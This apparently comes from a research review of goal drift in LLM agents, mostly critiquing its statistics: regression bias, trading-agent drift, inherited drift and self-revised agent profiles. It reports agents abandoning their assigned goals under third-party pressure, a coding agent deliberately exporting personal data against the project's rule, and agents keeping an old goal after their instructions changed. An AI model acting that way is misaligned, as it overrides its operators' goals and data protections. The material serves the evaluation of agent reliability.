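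Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force and cite correlations below −0.7 as further support, although two of the six are weaker than that. Each line also seems to be fitted to only seven points. Eight turns give seven changes, and all six rank correlations are values that seven pairs of numbers can produce.

### Noise around a fixed level

A negative slope can appear even when nothing carries over from one turn to the next. If D is a fixed level plus independent noise at each turn, the value after an unusually high one is likely to be lower because most values are lower.

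If the noise is e₁ on one turn and e₂ on the next, the change is e₂ − e₁. Each extra point of e₁ raises D by one point and lowers the change by one point, so the slope is −1. The change has twice the variance of D because it contains two independent noises. The line explains only the half of that variance that comes from e₁, so the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives a general formula for a similar problem in measuring patients' recovery, and it produces the same value when the first and second measurements are unrelated and equally variable.

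Without reminders, the slopes and R² values for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B are almost exactly what independent noise would produce. The GPT-4.1 result is more informative because the reference model was also GPT-4.1, so there should have been no divergence to correct. The regression still gave a slope of −0.96. It also gave an equilibrium of 1.8, which is hard to reconcile with Dongre and colleagues' statement that GPT-4.1 diverged from itself by less than 0.05.

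Independent noise fits the attractor model's equation as the extreme case of a 100% pull on every turn, even though no drift accumulates for the pull to undo. An agent whose behaviour never changed would produce this result if the measurement was noisy.

Medical researchers have run into the same problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials of blood pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial readings seemed to benefit most. The pattern disappeared under more suitable statistical methods. Some of those patients probably just had an unusually high reading on the first day.

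### Short random walks

The true slope for a random walk is zero, because its next step doesn't depend on where it is. But a line fitted to a short random walk tends to slope downwards.

A walk of three coin flips is short enough to check by hand. It starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 on each flip. If the first step is up, there are four possible walks:

| Steps | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Up, up, up | 0 |
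| Up, up, down | −1 |
| Up, down, up | −2 |
| Up, down, down | −1 |

The average slope is −1, and the four walks that start downwards give the same slopes. A walk that turns back looks as if something pulled it back. A walk that keeps going in one direction has a slope of only 0, so it can't cancel out the negative slopes.

The bias in the fitted slope shrinks as the walk gets longer. *Moment approximation for least squares estimators in dynamic regression models* (Kiviet and Phillips, 2003) reports simulations of random walks with a very small constant added to each step. The average fitted slope was −0.22 over 20 steps, −0.11 over 40 and −0.05 over 80. The slope roughly doubles each time the length halves, which suggests about −0.4 for ten steps and a steeper slope for seven.

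The statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed a test in 1979 that allows for this bias. It uses the same regression as Dongre and colleagues but has a stricter threshold. With 25 observations, the slope divided by its standard error must be below about −3 to reject a random walk at the usual 5% level, and the threshold is even lower for shorter series. If each published fit uses seven points, the R² values imply ratios between −1.4 and −3.6. Only the ratio for Llama 8B without reminders is below −3. An ordinary one-sided test, with a threshold of about −2, would count five of the six slopes as significant.

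Dongre and colleagues resampled the conversations and found that b remained negative, which makes it unlikely that a few unusual conversations produced the result. But independent noise and short random walks both tend to produce negative slopes, and resampling can't correct for either.

The slopes are steeper than the roughly −0.4 expected from a ten-step random walk, so noise around a level explains them better than a random walk does. A slow random walk could still be hidden in the noise. If the standard deviation is 4 for the noise and 0.5 for each step of the walk, the walk spreads runs by only 1.3 points after seven turns but by 10 after 400. A regression over the first seven turns would mostly reflect the noise, which would push the slope towards −1. Ecologists have a similar problem with shellfish, where counting errors exaggerate how much crowding raises mortality, according to *Estimation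 of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea*.

### What the reminders changed

According to the regression, reminders lowered the equilibrium for Llama 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the equilibrium for Llama 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. Dongre and colleagues nevertheless describe the downward shift as consistent across models.

The fit for Llama 8B with reminders is unstable. With a slope of −2.44, a run that is 1 point above the equilibrium of 17.6 should be 1.44 points below it on the next turn and about 2.1 above it on the turn after. Under this fit, D would swing more and more widely around the equilibrium.

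Reminders can also lower the estimated equilibrium without any lasting effect. Suppose D is always 20 except on the two turns with a reminder, when it falls to 10:

20, 20, 10, 20, 20, 10, 20, 20

A line fitted to these seven changes has a slope of −1.4 and an equilibrium of 17.1. But D returns to 20 right after each reminder. The regression treats the reminders as part of the model's normal behaviour, so it can't distinguish a lower resting level from brief dips.

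The τ-bench averages are better evidence that reminders help. Reminders reduced D by 7.5% for Llama 8B, 6.5% for Qwen and 11.8% for Llama 70B. A separate model, o1, rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and personality from 1 to 5. With reminders, its scores rose from 2.84 to 3.30 for Llama 8B, from 2.86 to 3.38 for Qwen and from 2.69 to 3.42 for Llama 70B. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, which probably makes the effect look smaller. Dongre and colleagues also mention reductions in D of up to 30% for Llama 8B, but these appear to come from a table whose D values are more than ten times smaller, a difference they don't explain.

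The effect of a reminder may not last. D usually fell right after a reminder, but in some cases it later began to rise again. In Leins and colleagues' longer conversations with a simulated student, reminders slowed the loss of character but didn't stop it. This looks more like slower drift than a move to a new equilibrium.

### What a distance hides

D can't be negative, so it measures how far a model is from GPT-4.1 but not in which direction. In the earlier example, a model that chose "but" 80% of the time would have the same D of 0.19 as the one that chose "however" just as often, even though the first would be too casual and the second too formal. A model that changed from one to the other during a conversation would start and finish with the same D.

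Two runs that level off at D = 15 could therefore have reached the same end state or opposite ones, so D can't distinguish a shared attractor from run-specific lock-in. Reani and colleagues' distance to the default persona has the same limitation.

Reply length in the rewriting task can show the direction of drift, because a reply can be too long or too short. In one published example with a limit of 130 words, Llama 8B wrote 118, 170 and 160 words on the first three turns, then 125 after a reminder. Plotting word counts for every run would show whether the model tended to overshoot or became erratic.

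### How far the levelling off extends

The results count against rapid, runaway growth in D over eight to ten turns, but they can't exclude slow growth. In the rewriting task without reminders, Llama 70B's changes had a standard deviation of 4.3 around the fitted line. A steady rise of 0.2 per turn would add only 1.4 over seven changes, which would be hard to see in that much noise, but it would add 80 over 400 turns.

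Other studies have found that models change in conversations this long or longer. Ko and Geiping cite work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other. Leins and colleagues cite later work by Robinette and colleagues in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. A model can drift and then level off, so these findings don't directly contradict the τ-bench results, but they make it risky to assume that those results hold for other tasks.

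*Agent Drift* (2026) suggests that drift accelerates over hundreds of interactions. Its stability score fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. These figures come from a simulation, so the acceleration may reflect the simulation's assumptions. The median workflow took 73 interactions to show detectable drift, far longer than the conversations that Dongre and colleagues measured.

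### A better test

Longer conversations would reduce the bias, but not enough on their own. Kiviet and Phillips found that random walks of 80 steps have an average fitted slope of −0.05, which is also the true slope for an attractor with a 5% pull. Averaging the slopes fitted to many such runs would not remove this bias.

One solution is to run the same analysis on simulated data with no restoring force. *Dynamics of a goshawk population across half a century* did this to test whether the birds' numbers grew more slowly when there were more of them. The slope was −0.22 in the real population, but it averaged −0.11 even in simulated populations without this effect. The study therefore reported only some evidence of a weak effect. Researchers studying dialogue could simulate both independent noise and random walks for comparison.

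Estimating the resting level from separate runs also reduces the bias, much of which arises because the regression estimates the level and the slope from the same short series. When the level is fixed in advance, the bias for a random walk is much smaller. *OLS Bias and MSE in a Unit Root Model* (Tsui and Xie, 2022) puts it at about −1.78 divided by the number of steps, or −0.02 for 80 steps. Statistical corrections can reduce the remaining bias, but *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) found that they don't remove it completely.

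A deliberate disturbance avoids both problems, because the experimenter chooses its size and timing. The experimenter could make two copies of a conversation whose score has levelled off, then add text to one that pushes it away from the goal and neutral text of the same length to the other. Both copies would then continue as usual, scored on a measure that shows the direction of change, such as word count or position on the Assistant Axis. If the score is just noise around a fixed level, the average difference between the copies disappears on the next turn. A weak pull toward that level removes the difference gradually, and a random walk leaves it in place. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per turn, 40 pairs of copies would measure the difference after 14 turns to within about a point.

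*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* reports an experiment of this kind with GPT-4o mini, which repeatedly read and continued its own text for 30 steps. Without a disturbance, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters of text about 35% of the time. Inserting 400 tokens raised the rate to about 67%. A study without undisturbed pairs might have attributed the full 67% to the insertion.

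Runs returned to their original cluster more often when the context held less of the earlier text. After a 400-token insertion, 36% of runs were still outside their original cluster at the end when the context held only the last 12,000 characters, compared with about half when it held the full history. With the full history and a 1,500-token insertion, the share rose to 75–80%. Some of the apparent returns with the shorter context probably happened because the inserted text had dropped out of it. A test for a restoring force needs to keep the inserted text in the context while measuring whether runs return.

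The experiment covered a single developer's models and measured clusters of text, so it can't show whether a model would return to a goal. τ-bench would be well suited to testing this. An experimenter could have the agent pressure a customer who has been told to spend little, until the customer starts accepting expensive offers, and then stop the pressure. The prices the customer accepts over the next 50 turns would show whether it returns to its original goal. The experimenter could also push other customers towards refusing everything, then check whether both groups return to the same level of spending.

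## Trading agents pressed to change their goal

Dongre and colleagues measure how far a model is from GPT-4.1, but not in which direction. Arike and colleagues can measure direction because each stock their simulated fund manager can buy serves either its assigned goal or a rival one.

### The simulation

The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. The goal in its system prompt is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each time step is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget, news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It has tools for looking up emissions and trading stocks. The two goals conflict. In one example quarter, analysts forecast growth of 8–11% for the high-emission stocks and less than 2% for the low-emission ones.

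In the pressure experiments, which last 30 quarters, the agent also receives messages that argue for the rival goal but never order a change. A pension fund might complain that the environmental mandate is costing retirees money, or a news article might praise a competitor for dropping its own mandate. Employees send unrelated technical questions as a distraction. Once the agent has acted against its goal, it starts to receive articles praising the fund's new direction. The effect is close to sycophancy, except that most of the pressure comes from third parties. Messages worked best when they offered the agent a way to be helpful or harmless, while blunt demands worked less well.

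Arike and colleagues used two versions of the system prompt. The weak version only stated the goal, while the strong version added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

### Drift through actions and through inaction

Arike and colleagues compare each test run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no rival goal. They measure drift through actions as the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. They measure drift through inaction only when the agent begins with the wrong portfolio. This is the extra share of the final portfolio that the agent leaves in stocks serving the rival goal.

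Suppose the goal is to cut emissions. In the baseline run, the agent puts 90% of its budget into low-emission stocks and finishes with 5% of its portfolio in high-emission ones. In the test run, the figures are 60% and 45%. Drift through actions is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and drift through inaction is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The maximum for both is 1.

The action score covers all purchases since the start of the evaluation. An agent that bought only the wrong stocks for 15 quarters and only the right ones for the next 15 would still finish with a score of 0.5 or more, even though it had returned to its goal. A high final score therefore doesn't show that an agent was still departing from its goal at the end of the run.

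### Results under pressure

All four models date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. With the weak prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The strong prompt reduced drift significantly in every case and nearly eliminated it overall. The relative reduction was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models.

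These two models also drifted furthest from profit under the weak prompt, with average scores above 0.9 over 20 runs. An average that high requires at least 17 of the 20 runs to have scored above 0.5, so nearly all of them moved the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini averaged between 0.5 and 0.6, which is harder to interpret. Every run might have scored about 0.55, which would be a shared tendency, or half might have abandoned profit entirely while the rest held to it, which would look like run-specific lock-in.

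### Pressure and a standing lean

All four models drifted further when the pressure favoured low emissions. A rough calculation can separate the effect of pressure, p, from a standing lean towards low emissions, l. Assume that pressure is equally strong in both directions and that the two pulls add. The lean then increases drift when the assigned goal is profit and reduces it when the goal is low emissions. Using the midpoints of the two ranges,

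p + l = 0.72 and p − l = 0.31,

so p is about 0.52 and l about 0.21.

These numbers are illustrative, and the midpoints hide differences between models. Based on the published ranges, the lean is between 0.07 and 0.18 for Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and between 0.27 and 0.34 for Sonnet and GPT-4o. The lean may not reflect a preference. Arike and colleagues point out that the messages for the two goals differed, and the environmental ones may have been more persuasive.

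Arike and colleagues used the strong prompt for all baseline runs, so a score under the weak prompt also reflects the difference between the prompts. An agent told only to maximise profit might buy some low-emission stocks from the first quarter, before any message could have influenced it. It would then receive a positive score without having changed over time.

### Noise that looks like drift

Arike and colleagues counted only drift away from the assigned goal. If a test run did better than its baseline, they set the difference to zero before averaging, so undirected noise can't cancel out. If the differences are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the average score is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. With s = 0.1, an agent with no drift would still score about 0.04.

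Random-walk drift would also produce a score that rises over time. The runs spread out in both directions, but those that move towards the goal count as zero, so they don't offset the rising scores of those that move away. A rising curve does not by itself show that drift is directional.

Noise can't explain the largest scores, however. No difference can exceed 1, and positive and negative differences must balance if the noise has no direction, so noise alone can't produce an average score above 0.5. All four models scored higher than that with the weak prompt and profit as their goal. To produce an average score of even 0.25, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.5. Noise could more easily explain the small scores under the strong prompt.

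Reporting the signed differences would help unless the baseline is already near its limit. An agent that invests 99% of its budget correctly can hardly improve, so almost any mistake will count as movement towards the rival goal. Leaving money unspent also counts, so either confusion or a change of priorities can raise the score.

### When a means becomes an end

Arike and colleagues also wanted to find early signs of intrinsification, in which an agent's means to a goal becomes a goal in itself. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside illustrate the distinction between means and goals with money, which people usually want for what it can buy. They suggest that if certain conditions often accompany an AI agent's success, the agent might begin to seek those conditions for their own sake.

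A system that learns goals from people's choices can make a similar mistake. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, her AI assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she enjoys vegetables or only wants to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a simple example to show that an agent that treats means as ends can produce highly undesirable outcomes in some environments.

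In the trading version, the agent's final goal is to minimise emissions, but it must first maximise profit until the fund manages $5 billion. It then has to notice that the fund has reached the target, buy low-emission stocks and sell its high-emission ones. Arike and colleagues set the switch in advance to happen after 2 to 64 quarters, and scored the next ten quarters. The longest first phase averaged about 91,000 tokens. All these runs used the strong prompt.

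| Model | Weak prompt, pressure against profit | Strong prompt, after a first phase spent on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift through actions in 240 runs; inaction of 0.72 after 64 quarters with pressure |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift that grew with the length of the phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5–0.6 | Without pressure, almost no drift through actions but growing inaction |
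| GPT-4o mini | 0.5–0.6 | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure |

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions. An agent could start buying the right stocks without selling the old ones, which looks more like an incomplete change of plan than an attachment to profit.

At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state its goal. The answers broadly matched the agent's behaviour. Agents that had drifted without pressure usually described a mixture of profit and low emissions. Under pressure, some agents, most often GPT-4o mini, named only profit.

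Two transcripts show that similar scores can have quite different causes. GPT-4o correctly stated that it should be cutting emissions, then recommended selling two high-emission stocks immediately. It apparently failed to act on a goal that it could still state. Haiku described both phases accurately, but added that it had abandoned its environmental constraints and was now in "pure performance maximization mode". This is closer to intrinsification, although the messages had also been urging it to choose profit.

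### Copying earlier behaviour

After a long first phase, the instructions are far back in the context, and that distance alone might weaken their effect. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Except for Haiku's inaction, drift was much lower than with the real history and rose only slightly as the message got longer.

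The researchers then restored the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies and tool results with a sentence of random characters. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. An agent that copied them completely would stop calling tools and receive the maximum drift score. The experiment therefore shows that models will copy even meaningless behaviour if the context contains enough of it, but not that they copy the pursuit of profit.

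Models that drifted more in the original experiment also tended to drift more here. For three of the models, Arike and colleagues correlated the two sets of scores across phase lengths, and five of the six correlations were between 0.70 and 0.89. But each correlation used only five points, so it had to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one did.

When the agent lost its context at the end of the first phase but kept its portfolio and instructions, drift no longer rose with the length of that phase. A larger and more complicated portfolio therefore did not cause the earlier rise. The result also limits what the experiment shows about intrinsification, because any attachment to profit disappeared with the context.

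*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar effect on accuracy. It varied the share of errors in a model's earlier answers and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, including in larger models. Because the turn number stayed the same, conversation length alone can't explain the drop.

But deleting the bad history doesn't always help. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) objects that earlier evidence came from histories inserted without any environment, where a mistake had no consequences outside the transcript. It reports that agents were most likely to repeat a failed tool call after the failed step disappeared from their history, and that deleting the step didn't raise their success rate. The trading agent may have had an easier task, because it could still look up its portfolio and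 see what it needed to sell.

### Why copying can lead to lock-in

Copying its own past purchases can keep an agent on its goal or lead it away. Arike and colleagues suggest that copying can protect an agent under pressure, because an agent that starts with the right purchases keeps making similar ones. But when the agent's goal changes and its context is full of purchases made for profit, copying them leads it away from its new goal.

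Suppose an agent makes one decision each quarter. Half the time it follows its instructions, and otherwise it copies a randomly chosen earlier decision. If it spends a first phase entirely on profit and is then instructed to pursue another goal, its chance of choosing profit again starts at 50%. After ten more quarters, that chance falls to about 21% if the first phase lasted two quarters, but only to 47% if it lasted 64.

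This agent always returns to its assigned goal eventually, but it takes longer after a longer first phase. Profit-seeking decisions fall to half of all the decisions in its history after about 7 more quarters in the first case and about 190 in the second. Someone evaluating the agent for ten quarters could easily mistake such a slow return for a permanent change of goal.

An agent that only copied its own past purchases would behave like Pólya's urn: chance in the first few purchases would largely determine where the run settled. Pressure or a lasting bias could make one outcome more common without making it certain. In the trading simulation, the articles praising a new direction would add to the effect, because two runs that differed by one early purchase could begin to receive different news.

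The original experiment can't show whether this happened after the first phase. Arike and colleagues generated only one first-phase history for each model and continued it 20 times. They also generated new histories whenever the agent finished with less than 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks. Suppose half of a model's possible histories led to complete drift and the other half to none. The 20 continuations of one history would then all score near 1 or all score near 0, and either result would look like a consistent trait of the model.

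Behavior in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, more closely resembles lock-in. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that fall into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recover. These meltdowns aren't clearly linked to the context window filling up. Runs of the same model can therefore end in very different lasting states. However, a meltdown is a loss of coherence and doesn't necessarily involve a new goal.

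### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading experiments with models from 2025, using GPT-4o mini for comparison. It scored drift by how the agent's money was allocated in each quarter, so an agent that corrected itself could return to 0. When the goal was profit and the pressure lasted 30 quarters, all the newer models stayed close to 0, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

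The newer models did much worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. They continued its transcript for ten quarters, with the pressure still in place. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the experimenters edited its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude in the table write out their reasoning before they act.

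| Model | After taking over from a drifted agent | After its own goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopted some of the drift | Kept the old goal |
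| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal |

The takeover results varied considerably between runs, even though every run continued the same transcript. Small differences after the takeover therefore affected whether some models recovered. But the experiment used only one drifted transcript, so it can't show how often other histories would have the same effect.

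Taking over a run after its goal had switched was even harder. GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters minimising emissions as a temporary goal, then ten more in which it should have been maximising profit. Of the models that took over from there, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0 within ten quarters. The others usually named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old low-emission stocks. In a similar run that Qwen had handled from the start, it called two such stocks "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because nobody had told it to sell.

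Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully from the drift under pressure only when the prompt stated that existing investments were part of the budget. Leaving that sentence out made much less difference to most other models.

When the model's own goal changed, its behaviour almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. This is consistent with strong copying, in which an agent either continues the pattern or breaks it. But Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed consistently, so chance did not decide the outcome of each run. They may also have missed the edit to their goal, since no new message announced it. The thinking version of Claude did notice the edit, and wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

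A model's general tendency to follow its system prompt doesn't predict whether it resists inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen followed the prompt more often than either version of Gemini, but it was more likely to inherit drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the prompt in every run.

Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, models were given the goal of treating insured patients before uninsured ones, but were pressed to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, every newer model except Qwen largely returned to the assigned goal. The task is simpler than trading, since it mostly involves sorting a queue. The result counts against the idea that models always move towards whichever goal seems kinder.

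### Coding agents under pressure from both sides

A test for directional drift should apply pressure both ways. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) did this for three pairs of values in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave each coding agent 12 requests in random order and a rule for the whole project. One rule required the agent to export user records without anonymising them. In some runs, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. Each experiment had ten runs per model.

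GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards privacy and security. When the rule favoured complete data over privacy, GPT-5 mini never broke it without the comments but nearly always broke it with them. When the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, the comments led GPT-5 mini to break it more and more often, and by the ninth request all ten runs did. The requests came in random order, so the later ones were probably not harder. Neither model drifted much when the rule protected privacy or security and the comments argued against it.

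Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. It began exporting personal data when told in comments that anonymising had reduced accuracy, and a second model that reviewed its code judged these violations deliberate. Not all language models, therefore, drift towards safer behaviour.

GPT-5 mini's results on privacy also show why the earlier sum for the trading agents is only illustrative. The model's lean towards privacy had no visible effect without comments, and comments against privacy had almost no effect, but comments supporting privacy produced nearly complete drift. We would not expect this pattern if the pulls simply added together. The results fit a threshold better, where the agent breaks the rule only when the combined pull is strong enough.

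Some of the comments were notices that legal or security staff had banned the practice "effective immediately". An agent that complied may have been following what it took to be a newer instruction from someone with more authority, rather than acting on a value of its own. Arike and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by never directly ordering agents to change goals.

Averages over ten runs can still hide lock-in. In the experiments on speed and security, one Grok run broke the rule on every request, while no other Grok run broke it at all. This split could arise because each run copied its first decision, or because that one run read the rule differently from the start. Editing the first reply and then letting the run continue would show which explanation is right.

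## Agents that rewrite their own memory, identity or weights

The trading and coding agents followed instructions that only people could edit. Other agents write some of their own instructions. They may revise a file describing their character, save notes for later sessions, or train on records of their own work. A change in their goals can then persist after the conversation in which it arose.

### How one event can change a self-description

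In *MICROVERSE* (2026), Ng, Joshi and colleagues built a simulated desert in which every step of this loop leaves a record:

1. On each turn, the agent reads its self-description, its surroundings and an index of its memories, then takes one action, such as moving, trading or attacking.
2. It may write a memory of what happened, with a score from 1 to 10 for importance.
3. When the scores of its new memories add up to a set threshold, the program shows it the most important ones and asks it to reflect.
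4. The agent rewrites its self-description or leaves it alone.
5. Every later turn begins with the current version.

In the main experiment, an agent reflected once the total importance of its new memories reached 60. An agent that saves a memory of importance 6 every turn would reflect every 10 turns, while one that saves a memory of importance 3 every other turn would reflect every 40. Agents that rate their memories as more important therefore reflect more often, which gives them more chances to change.

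The first two steps add most of the noise. The model picks its words partly at random, other agents interfere, and a chance meeting may or may not become a memory. If nothing else affected the revisions, the self-descriptions in separate runs would diverge in no common direction.

Reflection can give drift a direction, because the agent uses the same weights to rate every event and write every revision. If the model is slightly biased toward one kind of conclusion, that bias affects every reflection, as a shared prior affects every learner in Griffiths and Kalish's chains. The choice of memories can also add direction. Ng and colleagues told the agents to give their highest scores to threats, deaths, broken promises and tests of their central values, so an agent revises its character based on its most dramatic experiences, which may not be typical.

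The last step makes both kinds of change persist, so one early accident could influence the rest of a run.

### Twenty-five characters in a desert

All 25 agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. They were placed on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where a central source produced about 37 units of water per turn. Each agent lost 1, 2 or 3 units per turn, depending on the condition, and died when it ran out of water.

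Ng and colleagues gave each agent a profile with values, goals, a personality and "moral boundaries", or things the character refuses to do. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Vell, a poisoner, had only one boundary, "I will not kill a child", and Mire, a drifter, had none.

Each agent had an original profile, which never changed, and a current copy, which it could edit when it reflected. The program was designed to save the current copy at set intervals, whether or not the agent had revised it, because saving only after revisions would have overrepresented agents that changed often. The saved records were incomplete in the main experiment, but the saving worked in a later, shorter one.

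The main experiment had three runs at each of the three water costs, with up to 300 turns per run. The agents added 111 moral boundaries across the nine runs. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a cult leader, promised not to "use spiritual language to mask the will to power".

The theme could come from a shared tendency in the model, since it appears in such different characters. But the total of 27 doesn't show how many agents wrote these promises, and a few reflective survivors may have written many of them. In one run, for example, a water trader called Hale revised its profile five times and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". Ng and colleagues also identified the theme only after reading the results, and nobody repeated the coding independently.

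Because training makes models helpful and harmless, the researchers had expected ruthless characters to add rules protecting others more often than helpful characters added harmful rules. The run they describe in most detail gives little support for this. At the lowest water cost, the ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, but their rules protecting others rose by only one. Mire added five boundaries, four of which were about itself or had no moral content.

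The shorter experiment varied the threshold for reflection. It had one run of 40 turns at each threshold, all at the middle water cost.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision | Survivors out of 25 | Change in ruthless characters' rules protecting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 | 0 |

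Each of these agents revised its profile once. A lower threshold gives agents more chances to reflect, so the design itself should produce more and earlier revisions. The direction of the changes is more interesting, but the evidence is limited. The deeply helpful characters had no net change at any threshold, while the ruthless ones moved towards protecting others in two runs. Two runs would move in the same direction half the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

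### Why the cause remains open

Ruthless characters that become kinder may be reverting to the default assistant persona, as the sarcastic characters did in Reani and colleagues' conversations. But Ng and colleagues note that their design can't distinguish this explanation from several others.

The 25 agents share one world, where they compete for the same water and talk to each other. One early fight can affect many of them, so they don't count as 25 independent runs. With only one run per threshold, there is no way to tell how much the results would vary if the simulation were repeated.

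Deaths also determine which changes anyone can observe. Hale died before its first reflection in six of the nine runs. Mire survived four of its nine runs, while only about 5% of the helpful characters survived, so Mire had more time to revise its profile. Deaths also make the effect of scarcity hard to interpret. In the first run at each water cost, nine agents changed at the lowest cost and four at each higher cost. Scarcity might discourage change, or it might kill agents before they can reflect.

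The prompt may encourage a story of personal growth. On every turn, an agent sees its original profile next to its current one, and the opening instructions invite it to "become whoever you become". However, the reflection prompt discourages change by telling the agent that most reflections change nothing. Ng and colleagues haven't yet tested different wordings or hidden the original profile during reflection.

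They also lack a group of agents with no assigned character. If such agents wrote similar promises about self-deception, the promises would probably come from the model and the setting rather than from revising a ruthless or helpful character.

The measure is also biased towards finding moral improvement. A boundary is something the agent refuses to do, so a character that grew crueller would have little reason to add one. The coding scheme has categories for rules that protect others, rejections of commitment, and statements that are self-directed or not moral, but none for harmful rules. The measure could therefore detect a helpful character becoming worse only if that character lost a protective rule.

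Finally, an agent can revise its profile without changing its conduct. The simulation doesn't enforce an agent's boundaries, and Ng and colleagues haven't checked whether agents that added a boundary then respected it.

### Restoring an edited self-description

An agent may save memories while an edited self-description is in force. Tallam tested whether restoring the original description also restores the agent's behaviour.

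The original description told GPT-4.1 mini to reason carefully and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then repeatedly encountered user preferences for speed and confidence, and chose which interactions to save. Tallam later restored the original description but kept the saved memory. Another model judged the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as what to do about a suspicious payment.

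The score for decisiveness was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the edited one and 5.4 after restoration. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Tallam calls this hysteresis, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends on its past as well as its current description. The restored agent also matched its own description less closely, scoring 3.6 compared with 7.0 in every other condition.

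However, the memory contained users' requests for speed, and an agent might reasonably respect those regardless of its description at the time. The experiment needs a control agent that met the same users but kept its original description throughout. If that agent also scored 5.4, the users' preferences rather than the edit would explain the whole effect.

Tallam plans to add a condition that restores the description and clears the memory. But an agent in this condition would read the same text as one that had never changed, so it would necessarily return to normal, as Tallam acknowledges.

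A second experiment, with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to confirm the result. It compared the answers' embeddings instead of using a judge. After restoration, the answers were still 78% and 80% as far from the originals as before.

This experiment can't show hysteresis, though, because its memory was a fixed list of 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam prepared in advance. Nothing in the list depended on the edit, so an agent whose description had never been edited could have been given the same text. The figures therefore measure how much 50 short answers change a model's usual style. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters with the original description alone and 575 with the original description and the list.

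### Moving an agent to a new model

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test, keeping the files the same and changing the model. They gave three open-weight models the same persona, an office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the same memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners.

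The experiment tested each model on 96 workplace scenarios in 12 regulated fields. In each one, the model chose an option, the user challenged the choice, and a separate model judged whether the final decision followed the rules. With five repeats of each scenario under four conditions, there were 5,760 runs across all models.

Kang and colleagues ran every agent twice with the same files and called the difference in behaviour between the two runs replication variance. They count a change of model as identity drift only if it changes behaviour by more than this. A change of model happens all at once, so it can't show gradual drift, but comparing changes in behaviour with replication variance would improve most studies of drift over time.

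| Model | Decisions that followed the rules | Difference when repeated (points) | Effect of the persona and memories (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | −0.8 | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +0.2 | +1.2, not significant |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.5 | −0.2, not significant |

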